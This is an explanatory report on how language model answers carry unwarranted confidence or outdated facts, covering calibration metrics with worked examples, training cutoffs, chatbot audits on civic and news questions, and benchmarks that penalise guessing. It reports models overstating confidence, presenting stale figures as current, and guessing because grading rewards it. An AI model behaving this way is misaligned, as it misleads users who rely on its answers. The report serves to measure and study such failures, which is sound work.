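# Detecting Unwarranted Confidence and Outdated Content in Language Model Answers

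## What makes an answer overconfident or out of date

People use answers from large language models to choose treatments, prepare legal arguments, claim benefits and judge scientific conclusions. An answer usually contains several claims, which are statements a reader could check one at a time. A claim can mislead in two ways that its wording does not reveal. It carries unwarranted confidence if the answer presents it as more certain than the evidence, or the model's record on similar claims, justifies. It is outdated if it was once correct but no longer is when someone uses it. For example, the sentence "applicants may hold up to 10,000 euros in savings" reads the same whether the limit is in force, lapsed last spring or came from a guess.

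### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well in a very large collection of text. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of answers turns this predictor into an assistant. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Its answer about a drug or a statute reflects all the training documents that mentioned it, old and new, and the parameters contain no list of facts with dates and sources.

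Many assistants use retrieval, in which a search system finds documents when a question is asked and adds their text to the model's input. This can supply last week's facts, but Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that the system still has to determine when to search and how to weigh a document that conflicts with what the model would answer from its parameters alone. Some questions depend on the date without mentioning one ("who runs the agency?"). According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating the point where a model's knowledge ends, models with search can fail to recognize such questions or can get incomplete results.

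### Four things called confidence

Writers on the subject use "confidence" to describe an answer's wording, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is, the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the strength of the evidence. These can differ for the same answer. For example, an assistant might write without hedging that a drug halves the risk of relapse, and say it is 95% sure when asked, while the sentence's tokens have an average probability of 0.8 and the only research on the question is one trial with 40 patients.

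Most readers go by the tone of the text. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used a second model to score how decisive a model's written reasoning sounds, from 0 to 1. They first compared such scores with human ratings. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, solved 63% of a set of mathematics olympiad problems and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its decisiveness score fell only from 0.83 to 0.68, so a reader judging by tone would have noticed little of the difference in accuracy.

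Hedging phrases could still be useful if each model used them consistently in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, such as "it is likely", they measured how often repeated answers to the same question agreed with the sentence containing it, then averaged the results into a confidence level for that phrase. For GPT-5, levels estimated on one task were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same task and 0.26 on other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent (0.08 and 0.12), but its phrases all had nearly the same confidence level, so its choice of phrase revealed little about how confident it was.

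Confidence stated as a number looks more precise. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gives the example of a model that said with 93% confidence that Geoffrey Hinton had won a 2010 engineering award, which went to Michio Sugeno. One such error proves little, since a well-calibrated model is still wrong on 7% of the answers it gives with 93% confidence. A pattern across many answers is stronger evidence. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, 12 models of the GPT-4o generation and earlier stated 76.1% confidence on average when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

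Token probability comes from the model's computation and measures how expected an answer's words were after the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, calculate it as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long. In their tests on five open models, the same answers averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The confidence number a model states does not simply match this probability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two across 30 open models and found an average correlation of 0.135 on individual questions, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Ordinary users rarely see token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues,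 whose work *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reviews, found that people had more confidence in models' answers than the token probabilities implied.

The strength of the outside evidence is a property of the research and doesn't depend on any model. Medicine has formal scales for it, such as GRADE, which rates how much certainty a body of studies gives a conclusion. Evidence can be weak for a true claim or strong for a false one. In the early 1980s, only a little early research supported the true claim that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers. Through the 1990s, large observational studies supported the claim that hormone therapy after menopause protects women against heart disease, but in 2002 a large randomized trial of combined hormone therapy found no such protection. Such reversals are common enough that *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*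 (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) includes 395 once-standard practices that a later randomized trial overturned.

### Measuring whether confidence matches results

The definition of unwarranted confidence uses two standards, the evidence for a claim and the model's record on claims of that kind. Statistical methods can measure the record. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are correct. As an example, an imaginary model makes 200 claims using only two confidence levels.

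| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are correct, with each group weighted by its size. In the table, the gap is 0.20 for the 90% group and 0.10 for the other group. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.15. Real models produce many different confidence levels, so researchers sort them into ranges, usually ten, and the result depends somewhat on where the ranges begin and end.

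The Brier score does not require grouping claims into confidence ranges. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. In the 90% group, each right claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the group's score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. The 60% group scores 0.26 and the whole table 0.255. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, and it means a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to each claim.

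ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25% every time would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Scores ran from 0.103 for the best models to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and five of the 15 did worse than the honest guesser. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 with 70.5% of answers right, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7% right. The person made more mistakes but put less confidence behind them.

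AUROC instead measures how well a score separates right claims from wrong ones. For a confidence score, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A detector of wrong claims should score the wrong claim higher, but the arithmetic is the same. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 120 right and 80 wrong claims, which make 9,600 possible pairs. The right claim has higher confidence in 3,500 of them and the two tie in 4,600, so the AUROC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or about 0.60.

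If the model instead gives 60% to all 200 claims, its calibration becomes perfect and its ECE falls to 0, because 120 of the 200 are right. Its Brier score also improves, from 0.255 to 0.24. But its AUROC drops to 0.5, because identical scores don't separate right claims from wrong ones, so a reader can't use them to choose which claims to check. Yona and colleagues use the same constant, 0.6, to show why calibration alone is not enough to find errors.

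A model can also rank claims perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If it gives 95% to every right claim and 85% to every wrong one, with equal numbers of each, its AUROC is 1 because every right claim ranks above every wrong one, but its ECE is 0.45. A user who knew to accept only claims above 90% would make no mistakes, but one who took 85% at face value would accept claims that are always wrong. AUROC depends only on order, so inflating all the numbers without changing their order doesn't affect it.

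Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured a milder version in a real model. They asked Qwen3-4B trivia questions, had it judge its own answers, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the confidence score. The AUROC was a respectable 0.829, but the ECE was a poor 0.255. They attribute this to how the model was trained. Next-token prediction pushes probabilities toward the frequencies in the data, while reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a higher rating, pushes them toward the extremes. When the researchers gave the model another round of next-token training, its average ECE over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034. That training covered the same seven tasks, so the improvement may not carry over to other subjects. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when models stated their confidence as a number, with an ECE of 0.287 in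 models with instruction training and 0.191 in the versions without it.

A confidence ranking has to be very good to filter out most errors without losing many right answers. Yona and colleagues collected published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model with 25% errors and an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest were wrong also removed 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from about 0.95. Confidence appears even harder to estimate for long reasoning in specialist fields. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested more than ten methods on problems that included clinical, legal and financial ones. One method achieved the best AUROC,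 0.672, and another the best ECE, 0.148.

A confidence score can have a high AUROC even if it ignores the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a score that tracks only how hard each question is. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. Such a score helps identify which questions need care, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

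Comparisons between kinds of confidence are also fragile because a published score, such as an AUROC, depends on the model, questions and prompt used. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, token probability had a better Brier score than stated confidence in every model, though for GPT-4o the scores were close, at 0.09 and 0.10. Kim and Kang found that which measure does better can depend on the set-up. Reading the token probability after the original prompt instead of the bare question raised its average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, while stated confidence stayed at 0.702.

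### How content goes out of date

All of these measures compare a claim with the right answer, but the right answer can change in several ways that call for different checks.

An answer can become outdated because a fact changes, for example when a minister resigns, a clinic closes, or a price rises. Detecting this requires a recent observation. Or an authority may replace a rule, as when a medical society revises a guideline or a government redraws its districts. Such a change has an official date, and the old rule may still apply to earlier events, as last year's tax threshold does to last year's return.

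A claim can also become outdated when its source is withdrawn. A journal's retraction of a paper doesn't change the facts the paper describes, and the paper's conclusion may even be true, but the claim has lost the support that justified it. New evidence can also overturn a finding, as happened with the claim that hormone therapy protects against heart disease. "Outdated" is a slightly awkward word for that case because the hormones never did protect the heart, so "correct at an earlier date" has to mean correct by the best evidence of that date. Overturned findings are often the hardest to catch because there is no official announcement when the balance of evidence shifts.

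### Why a training cutoff is not a clean line

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. In *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5 and warns that the model may lack accurate information about later events. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* specifications list a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, although both are January 2026 for this model. For its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists June 2026. These models can still lack information from before that date and have some from after it.

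One reason an answer can be out of date is that the model learned from old copies of its sources. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff, the date to which its knowledge of a particular source actually corresponds. The effective cutoff often differed drastically from the reported one, particularly in newer models, and it varied from source to source. The paper traced this to the training data. A web crawl from a given month contains many older versions of pages, and the filters meant to remove duplicates let repeated versions through. A model with an official cutoff in June can therefore have knowledge of an encyclopedia that dates from years earlier.

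Another reason is that text about new things takes time to accumulate. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of new Korean words, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on words collected from the web was 69% for those first recorded in 2020, 56% for 2022, 57% for 2024, 42% for 2025 and 26% for 2026. The decline spans several years and is steepest at the end. Some correct answers on the newest words may be guesses, because a reader can work out certain compounds from their parts. Text is also sparse for older material that never had much presence online, which *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "Forgotten Past".

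A model can also have newer information and still give an outdated answer. Vietnam reorganized its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests whether models use the new one. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old map in 89 to 100% of their answers about units that the reform had absorbed into others. But most models that had the new information gave it when the question named the reform. The same model can therefore seem unaware of the reform or up to date, depending on whether the question mentions it. The researchers suspect that the large amount of older text in the training data is partly responsible, but they did not measure it.

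A model also has no built-in access to the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), the year a model treated as the present depended on how years and verb tenses occurred together in its training text. Developers can put today's date in the instructions, which helps some models. In *ViAdminShift*, four of the 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, gave fewer answers based only on the old map when the instructions contained a date after the reform. The share of such answers fell from 6–70% to 0–38% across the four models.

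### What elapsed time does to confidence

Outdated information can make an answer overconfident. Suppose facts of a certain kind change at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, so that a group of 100 sees about 20 changes in a year. The share of facts still unchanged after t years is e^(−0.2t), which is about 0.74 after 18 months. If a claim about such a fact was 95% likely to be right at the cutoff, the chance that it is still right 18 months later is 0.95 × 0.74, or about 70%.

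| Time since cutoff | Facts changed | Chance the claim is still right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 86% |
| 12 months | 18% | 78% |
| 18 months | 26% | 70% |
| 36 months | 45% | 52% |

If the model states 95% confidence for all such claims, it was perfectly calibrated at its cutoff but 18 months later has an ECE of 0.25. Its parameters haven't changed; it became overconfident because its content went out of date. A calibration test run in the week of the cutoff would not have shown this.

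The 0.2 is an illustration, and the rest of the calculation depends on assumptions that don't hold for real facts. The formula treats change as equally likely on any day, but many benefit rates and tax thresholds change on a fixed day each year. It also assumes that every change makes the claim wrong, that no claim becomes right again, and that a fact's chance of changing is unrelated to whether the model originally had it right. The last assumption is doubtful because frequently changing facts leave more old versions in the training data, so a model is probably less accurate on them from the start.

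For a single claim, the assumption that matters most is that all the facts in the group change at the same rate. Suppose half of them never change and the other half change at a rate of 0.4 a year. The average rate is still 0.2, and after 18 months about 74% of the claims are right, close to the figure in the table. But the stable claims are still 95% likely to be right, while the changeable ones are only 52% likely. A user who lowers their confidence in every claim by 25 points would distrust the stable ones for no reason and still trust the changeable ones too much.

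The age of a model's information must also be measured from its effective cutoff, which is the date of its version of the relevant source. If that version is a year older than the official cutoff, information that seems 18 months old is actually 30 months old, and the chance that the answer is right falls from 70% to 58%. If the model retrieves a document, the age is measured from that document's date, which helps only to the extent that the document was itself current.

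## Chatbots asked the same public questions every day

Asking a chatbot the same questions every day and comparing its answers with that day's facts can show when the answers go out of date. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks of such testing. The charity's staff questioned several leading chatbots (five, according to Disrupts' trade news item *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*). They annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support.

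They used five criteria:

- Factuality: the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the information is current, and the chatbot recognizes when its knowledge may be stale.
- Consistency: the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings of the question.
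- Civic responsibility: answers on democratically important questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation.

The timeliness criterion covers both outdated content and unwarranted confidence. An answer that gives last year's asylum support rate is out of date, but if it states the year, the reader can see that. If it presents the figure as today's rate, it is also overconfident.

On many questions the chatbots were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave a rule that holds in one part of the UK as if it held everywhere. A chatbot could easily make this mistake with voter ID, because people voting in person at a council election must show photo ID in England but not in Scotland or Wales. The answer "you need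 photo ID to vote in local elections" is up to date, but it shows unwarranted confidence because it applies the rule to voters the rule doesn't cover. Full Fact also found that the chatbots were uneven in attributing claims to sources, and that there were a few clear failures of consistency, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

### What daily repetition reveals

Suppose a chatbot gives an old benefit rate on 30% of days and the new one on the rest. Someone who tests it once has a 70% chance of seeing the right figure and missing the problem. Someone who asks once a day for 70 days would expect about 21 wrong answers, and their estimate of the error rate would usually be within 11 percentage points of the true rate.

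The order of the answers is just as informative, because the same number of errors can have different causes.

| Daily answers over ten weeks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Old and new figures alternate irregularly | The model has learned both, or its searches sometimes miss the new page |
| Old figure at first, then always the new one | The service caught up, through a new model or better search results |
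| Right at first, then always wrong | The fact changed and the answer didn't, or an update made the service worse |
| Old figure every day | The service lacks the new information or favors the old |

A tester who knows when the rate changed can often tell these explanations apart. If answers to many unrelated questions shift on the same day, the likely cause is a model update. A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times within a few minutes. This can reveal the irregular alternation but not the changes over time.

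In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put a neutral question about a claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They identified 39 major errors in five months but don't say how many questions they asked, so the error rate is unknown. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself after the fact check appeared, but two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real. Grok at first attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. When asked again, it dropped the remark but said that Mamdani was not the mayor, which would have been correct in 2025.

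The corrected answers often cited the charity's own articles, so the audit changed what it was measuring. The same could happen to the benchmark, because its report includes the questions and reference answers in an appendix. This lets outsiders dispute them, but any chatbot with search can also find them.

Repeating questions can also reveal changes in a service's behavior during a test. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned an ongoing audit of seven AI services before the 2026 midterm elections, using questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that campaign websites made up 4.6% of all citations and social media 6%. In October, the services instead cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media.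 A test confined to either period would have given a misleading picture of the services' sources.

In an October sample from that audit, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or leave out a required step. Error rates varied more by service than by question. About voting, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes errors such as Claude giving registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

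A repeated audit is harder to interpret when the questions change. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. The rate at which they did so rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025. The company attributes the rise to chatbots answering every question, when they had previously declined many. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This rate may be lower only because the claims, which came from that period's news, were easier to recognize as false.

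### Thousands of questions, and hundreds of journalists' judgments

The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, tested models on many different questions rather than repeating the same ones. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,066 question-and-answer pairs from 2,781 pages of the UK government's website, gov.uk. They used posts in online forums to guide the phrasing, so that the questions would sound like ordinary people's. The first tests covered 11 models without search and used 7,355 of the pairs, or 500 for the ChatGPT models.

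For each question, a small model split the reference answer and the tested answer into single claims and checked which of the tested claims the reference supported. If the reference has 10 facts and an answer makes 16 claims, 12 of them supported, its precision is 12/16, or 0.75. Recall is 12/10, capped at 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75, or about 0.86. Because recall counts supported claims rather than distinct facts, an answer that restated one correct fact ten times would score a perfect 1. Human checkers rarely found such overlaps, so this is a smaller problem in practice.

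Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 and median scores from 0.86 to 0.96. The averages were lower because most answers were good but a minority were very poor. The models rarely declined to answer or admitted not knowing, doing so in at most 1.37% of cases. The detector wrongly flags about 0.67% of ordinary answers, so only Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the highest rate, was clearly above the detector's own error rate. Answers with a disclaimer or advice to consult an expert counted as ordinary answers, so these figures don't measure how often the models hedged.

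*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. According to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week*, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the chatbots 30 questions, such as "Who is the pope?" Journalists assessed roughly 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context. They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%.

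A missing or wrong attribution could count as a significant issue, so the 45% isn't a factual error rate. Gemini's figure was 76%, which the study attributed largely to poor sourcing, as quoted in Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*. The 45% therefore isn't comparable with the 34.1% of election answers in which the think tank Demos found factual errors. Demos also tested a different mix of services, including the companion chatbot Replika. Its list of errors includes a wrong date for election day, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*.

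### Questions about the same day's news

Current chatbots can do well on recent events when search works. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated 150 multiple-choice questions a day for 14 days in February 2026 from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. They asked six chatbots all 2,100 questions with search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. On one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer without options to choose from.

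Most failures began with search. The researchers had three models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot did not find enough to answer the question, and in 32.7% it used a source on the same topic with different details. Only 1.8% were classed as confused timeframes or outdated information. That share probably understates how often outdated information causes errors, because the questions stated the day's date, which chatbot users seldom do, and because an answer taken from an older article could count as using the wrong source.

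Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, against 89 to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English pages that gave different figures, with little or no sign that they had switched sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) also reports a separate test of four chatbots in which each question contained one false detail. Accuracy fell from between 88 and 96% to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5.

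This audit asked new questions every day, so it can't show whether a chatbot's answer about the same fact changed from one day to the next. Daily accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points for the top three chatbots, 2.8 for Claude and 2.9 for GPT-5. Drawing 150 new questions a day would by itself produce standard deviations of about 1.7 to 2.0 points for the top three, 2.4 for Claude and 2.9 for GPT-5, so almost all the variation could come from the questions.

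### Who sets the right answer, and which product is on trial

A benefit rate is current if it matches the government's own page on the day someone checks. But gov.uk changes constantly, and Majithia and colleagues expect their reference answers to become outdated almost immediately, so they plan periodic updates. Until an outdated answer is replaced, a model loses points for correctly giving the new rule and gains them for giving the old one. Full Fact's small set is easier to keep current by hand.

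News has no equivalent of the official page for checking answers. BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language sources gave 10 to 12%. Suzgun and colleagues counted one chatbot's answer of 10% as wrong, though they describe answers of this kind as defensible general knowledge. In such cases, they measured whether the chatbot agreed with a particular article.

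Hand-checking limits the number of questions. Seventy daily answers to each of 22 questions make 1,540 answers per chatbot, but with so few questions, they are of little use for predicting how it handles a new one. If a chatbot is reliably right on 18 of the 22, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions runs from about 61% to 93%. This interval assumes the questions were chosen at random, but fact-checkers pick topics where errors matter. The benchmark is good evidence that these failures occur and recur, but weak evidence of how common they are across public questions.

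Companies mostly object that the auditors tested the wrong product. Responding to Full Fact's earlier trial, OpenAI said the test had used the programming interface, which developers use to connect their own software to a model, instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service. It also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the trial had used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel that few people use, and that its own retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. X did not reply about Grok. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI and Anthropic also disputed parts of the findings about chatbots' answers to voting questions.

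The objection has some merit. Suzgun and colleagues found that switching off search reduced accuracy by 31 to 46%, so the set-up can matter more than the choice between leading chatbots. But Google's retest is weaker evidence than it seems. Google ran it after the charity had contacted the company, when fact checks of those claims were already online, and in the trial, chatbots had often corrected themselves by citing such articles. A fair retest would have used the consumer service on the original day.

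Nobody can run that test later, because companies keep replacing the models. Suzgun and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to grade their April questions, and both were newer than the Claude and GPT models they had tested in February. Because of this turnover, the ODI advises governments against long contracts with whichever model is temporarily ahead. Auditors also need to record the model version, the date and whether search was on with every answer, since any of these could explain a change in the score.

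## Asking a model how sure it is, and letting it decline

Unlike an auditor, someone with a real question usually doesn't know the right answer beforehand, so the easiest warning to get has to come from the model, which can decline to answer or give a confidence score. Either signal helps only if the model declines, or gives a lower score, mainly when its answer would have been wrong.

### A test that doesn't penalize declining

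AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The model works without search or documents and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

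With c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and a questions declined, the two main measures are:

- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, so declining doesn't change it. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

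Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, which was 12%. The model declined or partly answered the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 57%. Rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51 to 63%.

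Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%. Its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best on the leaderboard. Together, these figures mean it answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. If it answered 60 of every 100 questions correctly, it answered fewer than two wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest.

Someone choosing a model would get 19 more right answers per 100 questions from Claude than from Gemini, but Gemini gives better warning. About 87% of the answers Claude gives are right, compared with about 97% of Gemini's under the assumed accuracy. On these figures, Gemini becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is probably true for a question about a drug dose but not for one in a pub quiz.

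A low hallucination rate is useful only if the model is also reasonably accurate. The third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions. On an earlier version, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0. In November 2025 that would have ranked fourth of 36 models, because only three scored above zero and the best reached 4.8. The best score has since risen to 67, which is real progress, especially since version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

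The leading score may come from more than one model, because Claude Fable passes some requests to another Claude model. The leaderboard labels its entry "Default Fallback". According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the earlier Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in a different set of Artificial Analysis tests, and the company counted those replies in the score.

The benchmark also barely tests for outdated answers, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025, the year of the test. An instruction to decline when unsure may not prevent such answers, because a model that learned an old benefit rate from hundreds of web pages has no gap in its knowledge to detect.

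### Why grading can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it declines. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that declines more often can look worse even if it makes fewer errors.

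If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

| Threshold for answering | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
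| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so it discourages only guesses that are more likely wrong than right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this threshold doesn't suit every use. They propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when errors matter little and decline when they are serious.

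Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce errors, they had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading this precaution lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring, it improved every model's score at every penalty above zero. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the precaution, the models answered too often even though they had been told the penalty for errors. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question.

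OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, argues that greater accuracy won't make the problem disappear, because some questions can't be answered by any model, however large or well equipped with search. A private person's unlisted birthday is an example.

A more serious problem is that better incentives make a model more willing to decline but don't show it which answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues' simulation showed that a model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well has to give up many right answers to avoid the wrong ones. Developers also keep some freedom in how they respond to incentives. Google and Anthropic compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet one has a model with a hallucination rate of 4%, while the other's best model has a rate of about 57%.

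### How researchers ask for a number

A model can only decline or answer, but a confidence number lets each user choose a threshold for accepting the answer. Researchers can ask for a probability together with the answer or in a separate request afterwards. They can also have the model choose from a scale of phrases. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Another method, called P(True), is to ask the model whether the answer is true and read the probability of the token "true".

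Simply asking a model how confident it is can work well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions and requested a probability with each answer. The AUROC was 0.937 for Claude and 0.956 for DeepSeek, so right answers nearly always had higher confidence than wrong ones. But the models made only eight and nine errors respectively, too few for a precise estimate.

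Those results also depended on careful grading. The automatic grader had marked several right answers wrong, for example when "Hazell" didn't match "James Hazell". A model that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if that answer is graded as wrong.

The researchers then reworded the question about the same answers, asking once for the chance that the answer was right and once for the chance that it was wrong. The model's stated confidence crossed 80% for 4 to 9% of the answers, depending on the model and wording. Someone who accepts every answer above 80% would have treated those answers differently because of how they phrased the question.

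### Why the numbers cluster near the top

Other models use only a small part of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers per mathematics problem from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers also clustered near the top. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a test of simulated consultations, models playing the clinician rated their confidence in almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5.

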